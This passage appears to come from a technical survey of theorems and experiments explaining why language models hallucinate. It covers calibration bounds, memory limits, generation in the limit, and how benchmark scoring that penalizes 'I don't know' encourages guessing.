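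A learner that has seen only A can't tell B from C and D, so it would need luck to match people exactly. The missing mass is 40%, and the second model gives a third of it to B, which is true, and the rest to C and D, which are false. If there were thousands of false statements instead of two, nearly all of the 40% would go to them.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of world and training data,

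g(H) ≥ M − Mis − 300ρ − 6.2/√n.

M is the estimated missing mass, and ρ is the largest possible ratio of true to false statements. Mis, the miscalibration, is the total variation distance between g and the human frequencies after averaging those frequencies within groups of statements that the model gives similar probabilities.

If 20% of a million training documents contain a fact that appears only once, and there is one true statement for every million false ones, the last two terms of the bound are 0.0003 and 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 19.35% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the minimum is 14.35%. Above a miscalibration of about 0.19, the bound no longer rules out any hallucination rate.

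The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give the unseen statements a total probability of nearly 20%. Averaging within groups can move only a little of this to statements in the training data, because each unseen statement has a tiny expected frequency and the unseen statements greatly outnumber the seen ones. The training data don't show which unseen statements are true, and only about one in a million is, so almost all of the probability on unseen statements falls on false ones. The factor of 300 comes from turning this result about averages into one that holds with 99% probability.

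Kalai and Vempala also give an algorithm that is almost calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most M, so no general lower bound can be much higher than M. It outputs a random unseen statement with probability M and otherwise a random statement from the training data. Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since the algorithm nearly meets it but would be useless as a chatbot because it gives Einstein's birthday no more often than a stranger's.

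The bound applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. But catalogs, indexes and authors' own web pages repeat the titles of books and articles, so the theorem gives no reason why models should invent references, although invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible instead.

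### From writing answers to checking them

Kalai and colleagues later derived a similar bound with an argument that covers more kinds of error. They show that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors. In the checking task, a fair coin decides whether the text comes from the training distribution p, which contains only valid texts, or is an error picked uniformly from E. Any language model can serve as a checker by accepting a text if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. If err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the checker's error rate, and err is the share of errors in the text that the model generates, then

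err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is a simpler measure of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of human text that the checker accepts.

The proof handles the checker's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the checker accepts appears in the checking task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high.

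The checker can also reject valid texts. If it rejects a share r of human text, this adds r/2 to its error rate. By the definition of δ, it must then reject at least r − δ of the model's output. The valid texts it rejects have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the rejected output, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, consists of errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

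A nearly identical bound holds for questions. |V| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any one question, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, that those answering always give the date, and that the checker is perfect on the other 80%. For the missing birthdays, no checker can do better than chance on average, so err_iiv is 10%. The model's error rate is then at least 0.20 − 2/364 − δ, or about 19.5% if the model is calibrated.

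The earlier theorem gives no useful bound here because, with one true date for every 364 false ones, the term 300ρ is about 0.82, far more than the missing mass. The newer bound is useful even when each question has only a few hundred possible answers.

The bound also covers errors that missing facts don't cause. A trigram model, an old type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should end with "his mind", but a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A version of the bound for questions with exactly one valid answer proves this without assuming calibration.

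### Whether training produces calibration

Neither bound on missing facts constrains a badly calibrated model, so it matters whether pretraining makes models calibrated. Pretraining minimizes log loss, the average of −log q(x) over human texts x, where q is the model's distribution. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text that the checker accepts by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction lowers the loss. A model that has reached a minimum therefore has δ = 0, provided that it is flexible enough to allow such adjustments.

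But the improvement in loss may be small. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the other 1%. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, but its log loss per document is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than the ordinary model's, which is little compared with the total for a long document. A model can therefore have a low loss and still rarely hallucinate. The argument requires training to get so close to a minimum that not even small improvements remain.

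OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed. However, Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over freely generated statements, which is much harder to measure.

### When the training data include "I don't know"

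One might try to prevent hallucinations by training on examples of people admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. In their model, each question c has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Each training example for c contains that answer with probability α and "I don't know" otherwise, where α may differ between questions.

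Let s be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, with s = 20% and 100 million examples, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the third term is much larger, so the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 7.7%.

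Adding admissions of ignorance to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model copies how often people abstain. Suppose half of all texts about obscure birthdays say "I don't know" and the other half give the date, which their writers knew. A calibrated model also abstains half the time, but the rest of the time it has to guess a date.

Kalai and colleagues set out the proof in the supplement to the 2026 version. Its central step is that answers absent from the data can't affect training, so the proof can treat them as chosen at random after training has finished. By then the checker is fixed, and on average it can't do better than a coin toss. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorizes the answers it has seen, abstains as often as people do, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above s, so the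 bound is nearly exact.

### Saying anything new

Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucinations. They define a model's innovation rate as g(U), the probability that it outputs a statement absent from the training data. All statements in the data are true, so a model can hallucinate only by innovating.

The converse is nearly true. Suppose at most K statements are true and each statement in the unseen set U is equally likely to be true. That likelihood can't be more than K/|U|, because otherwise the expected number of true statements would exceed K. So any unseen statement the model might output is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

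Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. For any failure probability η between K/|U| and 1,

g(H) ≥ g(U)·(1 − K/(η|U|))

with a probability of at least 1 − η. With 10,000 true statements and 10 billion unseen ones, for example, we can be 99% sure that at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

A model could repeat one fact 98% of the time and say something new the other 2%. It would be so badly calibrated that Kalai and Vempala's bound would set no minimum on its hallucination rate, but it would still hallucinate almost 2% of the time. Giving up calibration removes hallucinations completely only if the model stops saying anything new.

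A second bound is weaker but nearly certain to hold: with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least g(U)/(K + 1). If a model spreads its output over many new statements, only some of them can be true, and if it concentrates on a single new statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

Without the assumption of equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the size of the training data, n, grows, and it eventually becomes trivial. This left open the possibility that a model trained on enough data could innovate without hallucinating. *Innovation* rules that out, because its bounds on the hallucination rate don't depend on n.

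The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. A model that has learned arithmetic can innovate without hallucinating by writing a correct sum that nobody has written before. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback about truth could reduce hallucinations while a model keeps innovating.

One test of the connection between innovation and hallucination used simple models, trained on 2,350 customer reviews, that predict each word from the few words before it. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, as judged by one person and four language models. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the test shows more about whether the new text made sense than about whether it was true.

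### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on Kalai and Vempala's theorem. They call a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a monofact. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word or entry from the one before it, on 10,000 IMDb film records per model. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the share of monofacts by varying how often records repeated.

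As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A calibrated model's rate would have come close to 100%, but miscalibration also rose with the share of monofacts. For the bound to hold when every fact was a monofact, miscalibration must have been at least about 0.44. The theorem guarantees only a minimum hallucination rate, while the experiment found that the actual rate rises with the share of monofacts.

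They then made some models less calibrated on purpose. In one set of tests, they gave extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of the training data, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate.

In a more realistic test, four small, older language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) were trained further on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The share of monofacts ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with a smaller share hallucinated less and learned faster.

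Miao and Kearns used biographies with a monofact share of 27.65% and repeated 5% of them ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose in the smaller T5 model, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucinations more common, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages helped none of the models. Miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theorem guarantees, but the GPT-2 results show that adding miscalibration doesn't necessarily lower the actual rate.

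The 40% reduction applies to biographies that the model wrote freely. Miao and Kearns also gave the models prompts such as a name followed by "'s birthday is" and checked the completions. Accuracy on this test stayed about the same after the repetition began, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving. A model that writes freely can avoid mistakes by writing about people who appear often in its training data, which doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also become biased toward the repeated examples.

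### How the conflict differs from image restoration

A restoration algorithm can face the tradeoff even with a perfect model of what pictures look like, because each degraded picture has lost details. In question answering, a model with g = p would never state a falsehood, and no detector could tell its output from human text, so perfect realism and perfect accuracy coincide, as they do in converting dates. Kalai and colleagues likewise note that a perfect predictor with infinite error-free training data would generate no falsehoods. The conflict arises because a real learner must infer p from finite data.

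More data can therefore weaken the conflict. If there are N equally common facts, the missing mass after n documents is about e^(−n/N), which is 37% when n equals N and 0.7% when n is five times N. Real facts vary far more in frequency, and many appear in only one place. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections with a long tail of rare items, the share of distinct items that appear only once often stays constant as the collection grows. But the missing mass can still fall, because it is estimated by dividing the number of items that appear once by the number of documents, not the number of distinct items.

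Whether guessing makes a model more realistic depends on what information the detector has. Suppose that human respondents always give correct birthdays and that 20% of the questions are about people absent from the training data. For these questions, one model guesses a date at random and another replies "I don't know". Both models answer all the other questions correctly. The table shows how often the best detector can tell from a single reply whether a model or a human wrote it.

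| Reply about unseen people | Detector with everyone's birthday | Detector with only the training data | Share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random date | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | 60% | 60% | 0% |

A detector with a list of everyone's birthdays can recognize a wrong date as easily as an admission of ignorance, so guessing doesn't make the model's output more realistic. Guessing helps only against a detector without the facts, and most people who ask a question are in that position. Even then, asking about the same person twice can expose the guessing, because a random guess will usually change, as DeepSeek's did.

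The random guess is a form of posterior sampling, since it picks one of the answers consistent with the training data. In image restoration, posterior sampling at most doubles the smallest possible squared error. Here it raises the share of false answers from zero to 20%, so no such factor limits the increase. The conflict exists only because the model can decline to answer. If it had to name a date, every guess would be wrong with probability 364/365, so choosing at random would be no worse than any other method.

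### Truth, clues and retrieval

Kalai and Vempala's basic model equates truth with what people might write, but they note that the true statements could be specified separately without changing the results. The proof still holds if everything in the training data is true and the unseen truths are rare and impossible to pick out. But real training data also contain falsehoods, and a perfectly realistic model would repeat them as often as people do. Realism and truth then conflict even with unlimited data, as they do with the XSum references.

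Real facts can also be partly predictable. Someone may eat the same lunch every day, and a name may hint at a hometown. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by letting the likeliest unseen statements be up to k times as likely as the average one, which changes the term 300ρ to 300kρ. In the earlier example, with a million false statements for each true one, k = 1,000 raises this term to 0.3. This exceeds the missing mass of 20%, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a billion false statements for each true one, the term would be only 0.0003. How much the theorem guarantees therefore depends on the type of fact.

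Retrieval, in which a system searches for documents before it answers, reduces the missing mass. *Innovation* suggests treating the searchable documents as part of the training data. If a search engine can find three quarters of the missing facts, a missing mass of 20% falls to 5%. When a retrieved document contains the answer, the task resembles summarization, and errors are not statistically inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable however good the search is.

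The model can still abstain on those questions. The model in the table that says "I don't know" about unseen people makes no errors. The bound allows this because δ is 0.2. The checker accepts all of that model's replies but only 80% of the human ones, since it rejects the correct dates that the model never gives. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. As a counterexample, they describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

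A language model would also have to recognize which questions its training data cannot settle. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity, its word probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. Developers could use these signals to make a model abstain, but they have little reason to, because common benchmarks score "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

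## Limits from coverage, memory and computability

The calibration theorem is one of several results that researchers cite as proof that language models must hallucinate. Others concern the range of texts a model can produce, its memory for facts, the limits of computation, and how a model combines the knowledge in its parts. Each result rules out some ideal combination of properties, but that combination rarely includes plausibility.

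### Generating valid text from an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes text generation as a game. An adversary picks a "language" K, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. The generator knows the list but not which language the adversary picked. The adversary reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string it hasn't seen, and nobody tells it whether the output was valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K.

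For example, suppose the strings are integers and the candidates are all evenly spaced sequences that extend forever in both directions. After seeing 7 and 12, the generator can safely output 17, 22 and 27, because every candidate that contains 7 and 12 also contains these.

The learner may never find out which sequence K is, though. The adversary can reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If this goes on forever, K is the set of all whole numbers and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. Mark Gold used such a game in 1967 to show that naming K is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly for which lists of candidates it is possible.

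Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generating from K, unlike naming it, is possible for every such list. At step t, their method takes the first t candidates and discards any that lacks a string revealed so far. It then keeps a remaining candidate only if it is contained in every remaining candidate earlier on the list. Each candidate it keeps is therefore contained in the one kept before it, and the method outputs a new string from the last one kept.

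Suppose K is number 50 on the list. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K lacks some string of K, and the method discards it when the adversary reveals that string. The method can discard at most 49 candidates this way, so after finitely many steps every remaining earlier candidate contains K, and K stays in the nest permanently. The innermost set is then K itself or a part of K, so every output is valid.

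That part may be very small, however, and can keep shrinking. Early in the game, the method may choose a set that is too large and output invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later it may draw on only a small part of K, which they compare to mode collapse, the tendency of some image generators to produce only a few kinds of picture. They left open whether a generator could avoid both problems.

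### Every valid string and no invalid ones

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of candidate languages, a generator can't have both consistency and breadth. A generator is consistent if it eventually produces only unseen valid strings, and it has breadth if it can eventually produce all of them. For example, a model that only ever says "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has no breadth.

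A small example shows why the two requirements conflict. Let the candidates be the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number n, the set of all positive whole numbers except n. The adversary withholds 1 and reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this continued forever, 1 would be invalid, so a consistent generator must at some point become unable to produce it. The adversary then reveals 1, withholds the smallest number not yet revealed until the generator can't produce that one, and keeps repeating this process. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set, but at infinitely many steps the generator was unable to produce some valid number.

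Kalavasis and colleagues prove the general result by turning a generator with both properties into a method for identifying K. Suppose we can check whether the generator could ever produce a given string. Once the generator has seen enough data, a string belongs to K exactly when the adversary has already revealed it or the generator could produce it. We can then test which strings are in K and always guess the first candidate on the list that fits the results so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of K eventually conflicts with some result, so the guess settles on K. But Gold and Angluin showed that no method can identify K for most lists, so no such generator can exist for those lists. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove the result for training strings drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary.

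The proof requires that we can check what the generator could produce. This check is possible for any system that writes one token at a time and does finite computation for each, including today's language models. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently studied a closely related requirement they call exhaustive generation. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, later work by both groups extended the impossibility result to all generators.

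If the training data also include invalid strings, and every string is labelled as valid or invalid, a learner can identify K from any list of candidates and then generate with both consistency and breadth. In the example with whole numbers, a single label marking 7 as invalid settles which candidate is K. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. However, their positive result requires every possible string to appear eventually with a correct label, which no real feedback process comes close to providing.

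The impossibility result also depends on strict definitions, which concern what a generator can produce, not how often it does. A model that gives one false sentence a probability of one in a trillion is inconsistent, and a model that can't produce one obscure truth lacks breadth. In the example, a generator that outputs any number above the largest it has seen is eventually consistent, and at each step it misses only finitely many valid numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that even missing only finitely many is impossible if the generator's range must also eventually stop changing, which this generator's range never does.

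Breadth is also different from distributional realism. Suppose the training texts are random draws from an error-free source, and a program repeats one of them at random. Its output is never false, and the total variation distance between that output and the source shrinks to zero as the training set grows. But the program has no breadth, because it never produces anything unseen. The theorem therefore establishes a tradeoff between truth and breadth, while a system with enough data can come as close as we like to perfect realism without making any errors.

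### Rare errors in exchange for coverage

Later work measures how much of K a generator covers, rather than requiring full coverage. The strings have a fixed order of preference, with simpler or more plausible ones first. Coverage is the share of K's early strings that the generator produces before the adversary reveals them. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues report in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) that an existing algorithm covers half of K and eventually stops making errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal every second string before the generator produces it.

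Ganju and colleagues add deadlines, counting the string in position j only if the generator produces it by step D(j). They prove that for some lists of candidates, a generator that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee to cover any fixed share of K on time, however late the deadlines are.

The proof uses a chain of nested languages whose union is a larger language. Each language in the chain makes up a vanishing share of that union. The adversary reveals strings from one small language for a very long time. During that time, a generator that must avoid all errors can output only strings from the small language, because that language might be K. By the time the adversary reveals a string from outside it, the deadlines for most of the other strings have passed.

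An occasional guess outside the small language solves this. The guess is a hallucination if the small language is K, but it adds coverage if K is larger. Ganju and colleagues give a randomized algorithm that again covers half of K on time, with an error rate that falls toward zero, though the errors may never stop. Even with this relaxation, the deadlines must grow faster than in proportion to j.

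They also find how many errors the algorithm needs. If the deadline for string j is step j², the error rate can fall at best about as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of outputs so far. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 1,000 errors in the first million outputs and 10,000 in the first hundred million. The errors soon become rare, but in the worst case a generator that stopped making them would lose nearly all its timely coverage.

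### The memory needed to reject false claims

Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't account for invented references, which they suggested might result from limited model capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) describes precisely how limited memory could cause errors even about facts that a model has seen.

The setup assumes u equally plausible claims, of which n, chosen at random, are facts. The facts are sparse, meaning that n is tiny compared with u. The model sees every fact in training, and every other claim counts as false, so the model only has to recognize what it has seen. For each claim it returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its memory is the number of bits of information that its parameters hold about which claims are facts.

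Let μ_K be the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution of scores on false claims. Guo and Li prove that as facts become sparser, the memory needed per fact approaches the smallest value of

KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x))

that the permitted error levels allow. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly the scores separate facts from false claims.

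The simplest case is a filter that accepts every fact and a share ε of the false claims. Because it never rejects a fact, the sum has a single term, log₂(1/ε). Accepting 1% of false claims takes 6.6 bits per fact, accepting 0.1% takes 10 bits, and each further bit halves the share accepted.

The formula comes from a counting argument. We start with a long list, fixed in advance, of random sets that each contain 1% of all claims. Each set has probability 0.01ⁿ of containing all n facts, so we have to look through about 100ⁿ sets to find one that does. Recording its position on the list takes n·log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.6 bits per fact. The filter then accepts every claim in that set, including the false ones.

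The filter can save memory by forgetting some facts:

| Facts accepted | Bits per fact, 1% of false claims accepted | Bits per fact, 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Alternatively, the filter can keep using 6.6 bits per fact and use the memory saved by forgetting to reduce false acceptance. Forgetting 10% of the facts then lowers the false acceptance rate from 1% to about 0.42%. A filter can avoid accepting any false claims without using memory if it rejects everything, but if it must accept some facts, the memory it needs grows without limit as the universe of claims does.

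A system with a low false acceptance rate can still accept many false claims. If there are a billion plausible claims and 1,000 of them are facts, a rate of 0.1% lets through about a million false claims, or a thousand for every fact. Reducing this to one false claim per fact takes about 20 bits of memory per fact. The 0.1% rate may be good enough for checking claims that arrive at random, but it is far too high for a system that generates text by picking among the claims it accepts.

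### Confident errors

Guo and Li show that under log loss, the best strategy for a model that returns confidence scores is to give every fact the same high score and most false claims a score of 0. The remaining share q of false claims gets the same score as the facts. This strategy requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. A false claim saves memory only if it gets a score that facts also receive, so marking doubtful claims with middling scores would add to the loss without saving memory.

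No threshold can separate those false claims from the facts, since their scores are identical. Guo and Li point out that any rule for accepting or rejecting claims is a filter of this kind. A more cautious rule can accept fewer false claims, but only by rejecting more facts or using more memory.

In their first experiment, they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings, which served as the facts. Storing these strings without error would take about 58 bits per string, but the networks had only 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the facts and a fresh random sample of false strings.

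Most false strings scored near 0, but some scored high enough to overlap with the facts, as the theorem predicts. The separation between the two sets of scores corresponded to about 12% more bits than the theoretical minimum for the networks' errors. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. When Guo and Li gave facts more weight in training, the networks recognized more of them but also accepted many more false strings. With a low weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at the predicted values.

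The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li froze those parameters and trained only 104,448 or 208,896 added ones. The 10,000 facts were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had a genuine four-digit prefix and a correct check digit, so they looked real. In all twelve runs, the separation of the scores was within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum for the errors made. The model learned faster than the networks trained from scratch, but the information about ISBNs it had from pretraining didn't measurably improve the balance between memory and error.

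These experiments support the theorem's account of what errors look like when memory is limited, but they limited memory by design. A model with a billion parameters that each store 2 bits could hold 200 million facts at 10 bits per fact. Guo and Li argue that far less is available in practice, because training discourages pure memorization and prioritizes knowledge of language and reasoning. In the second experiment, the added parameters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, so usable memory can be much smaller than a parameter count suggests. That result doesn't show how much memory a large commercial model devotes to obscure facts.

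Plausibility affects this theorem's result only through the size of the universe of claims. A given error rate matters more when more false claims sound as good as the facts. The theorem assumes that all the claims are equally plausible, so a model can't become more truthful by accepting less plausible ones. It has to use more memory, look facts up in an external source, or reject more facts.

### Questions chosen to defeat a model

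Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for every input, and count any other output as a hallucination. For any list of models that a computer can generate, they construct a computable f on which every model in the list hallucinates.

The construction is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Once the models and inputs are numbered, the correct answer to input 1 is defined to differ from model 1's output, the correct answer to input 2 to differ from model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to input i differs from the outputs of all the first i models, each model is wrong infinitely often. The same result holds for any single model, which can be treated as a list with one entry.

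The function f is built to disagree with every model on the list, so the theorem doesn't show that any model is wrong about sharks or the Eiffel Tower. Because f is computable, some program outside the list gets every answer right. Kalavasis and colleagues consider the result much easier to prove than their own. A model obviously can't always predict the next digit in an arbitrary sequence of 0s and 1s, since either digit could follow the ones so far.

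Xu and colleagues also give tasks that are too long for current models, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than 10¹⁵ such strings. A model will fail at this, but its output needn't be plausible. By the formal definition, a blank page or "I don't know" is as much a hallucination as a convincing false list, although Xu and colleagues say in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also note that the theorem for single models doesn't apply if the model gets information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

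*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar argument to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still give wrong answers extremely rarely. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and all later ones incorrectly gives a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

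Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection in general form in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, if something is known in advance about the lengths of the inputs. They assume nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so the amount of data needed could be enormous. But they conclude that practical problems with hallucination come from the data or the training method, not from the diagonal argument.

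### More confidence than the parts supply

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) studies how a model combines the partial knowledge in its components, such as the attention heads that pass information between words. It proves that when the components compete over a fact they all contain, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: each component's contribution truthfully reflects its knowledge, every relevant component contributes, the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports, and the answer shows no more confidence than the components supplied.

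Karpowicz proves related results for components that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer. The result for probabilities relies on Jensen's inequality. If two components assign probabilities of 80% and 20% to the word that comes next, their average is 50%. The log loss of that combined forecast is 0.69, which is better than 0.92, the average of the components' separate losses. Karpowicz treats this kind of surplus as confidence that didn't come from the components.

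The revised paper states that excess confidence does not prove an answer false, since a correct answer can come with it too. In the transformer, the size of the surplus also depends on how we divide the network into components, so a different division changes the surplus without changing the output.

Karpowicz's opening example does involve judged plausibility. A model asked how a negotiation ended could truthfully answer that the two countries were discussing trade and that it has no information about the outcome. An invented agreement to cut tariffs by 15% might satisfy the reader more. The theorem doesn't measure readers' satisfaction, so this conflict depends on what people prefer rather than on the proof.

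### What each theorem trades

| Result | What conflicts | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Truth and full range | Labeled invalid examples, or a narrower range |
| Ganju and colleagues | Truth and timely range | Errors that become ever rarer |
| Guo and Li | Truth and storage | More memory, external lookup, or rejecting more facts |
| Xu and colleagues | Truth and generality | A narrower set of tasks, or outside information |
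| Karpowicz | Limited confidence and ideal use of knowledge | Components that don't compete, or a different way of counting confidence |

None of these results shows a tradeoff between truth and distributional realism. The calibration theorem comes closer to showing one, because calibration is a weak form of realism. As in question answering, a perfect imitator of an error-free source would make no errors. It would produce every valid string and no others, accept exactly the facts, and compute f. Finite data, finite memory and the limits of any single program can prevent a model from imitating the source perfectly, but they make it less realistic as well as less accurate.

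## Answering "I don't know" and what it costs

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, so the lower bounds on hallucination for calibrated models don't constrain it. Its replies are also fluent English. But its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is zero. How much coverage a model must give up to avoid falsehoods depends on how well it can pick out the questions it would get wrong.

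### Which questions to decline

Let q be the chance that a model's answer to a given question is correct. Answering that question adds, on average, q correct answers and 1 − q wrong ones. A model that could estimate q perfectly would do best to answer the questions with the highest q first, stop at some point, and say "I don't know" to the rest. The possible stopping points form the frontier of best tradeoffs between correct and wrong answers.

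Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 40 questions, a 70% chance on 20 and a 30% chance on another 20. The last 20 ask for strangers' birthdays, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The table gives the expected results under three scoring rules. All three award one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", but they differ in how many points they deduct for a wrong answer.

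| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| 60 | 52 | 8 | 52 | 44 | 28 |
| 80 | 58 | 22 | 58 | 36 | −8 |
| 100 | 58.05 | 41.95 | 58.05 | 16.1 | −67.8 |

Each further step of abstention gives up more correct answers per error removed. Declining the birthday questions removes almost 20 errors and loses about a twentieth of a correct answer. Declining the 30% questions as well removes 14 more errors and loses six correct answers. Declining the 70% questions too removes only six more errors and loses 14 correct answers.

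### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks use the rule without a penalty. A guess then can't lower the score and raises it by q on average, so the best policy is to answer all 100 questions, including those about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing. In their example, a model that admits uncertainty and never hallucinates scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure.

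The reward for guessing depends on the type of question. In the invented test, guessing the 20 birthdays adds only 0.05 points on average. If those were multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing would add an average of five points.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after pretraining because developers tune their models to do well on tests scored this way. They doubt that more hallucination benchmarks would help much while the main benchmarks still penalize uncertainty, and they cite the 2025 AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead.

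### Penalties and confidence targets

Suppose a wrong answer costs λ points. The expected score for answering is q − λ(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a target t, we can set

λ = t/(1 − t).

The expected score is then (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when q is above t and negative when it is below. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. In the table, a penalty of 1 makes it best to answer 60 questions, and a penalty of 3 makes it best to answer only the 40 with a 95% chance of being right.

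A test can also give credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns r, a model should answer when its probability of being correct, q, exceeds (1 + r)/2. With r = 0.3, the threshold is 65%.

No fixed penalty for wrong answers suits both a pub quiz and a question about drug doses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) develops a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state the target t in the prompt. A model that follows the rule and estimates q correctly will be right on at least a share t of the questions it answers, because its chance of being right on each one exceeds t, but an overconfident model will fall short of that share.

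### How the leading models answer

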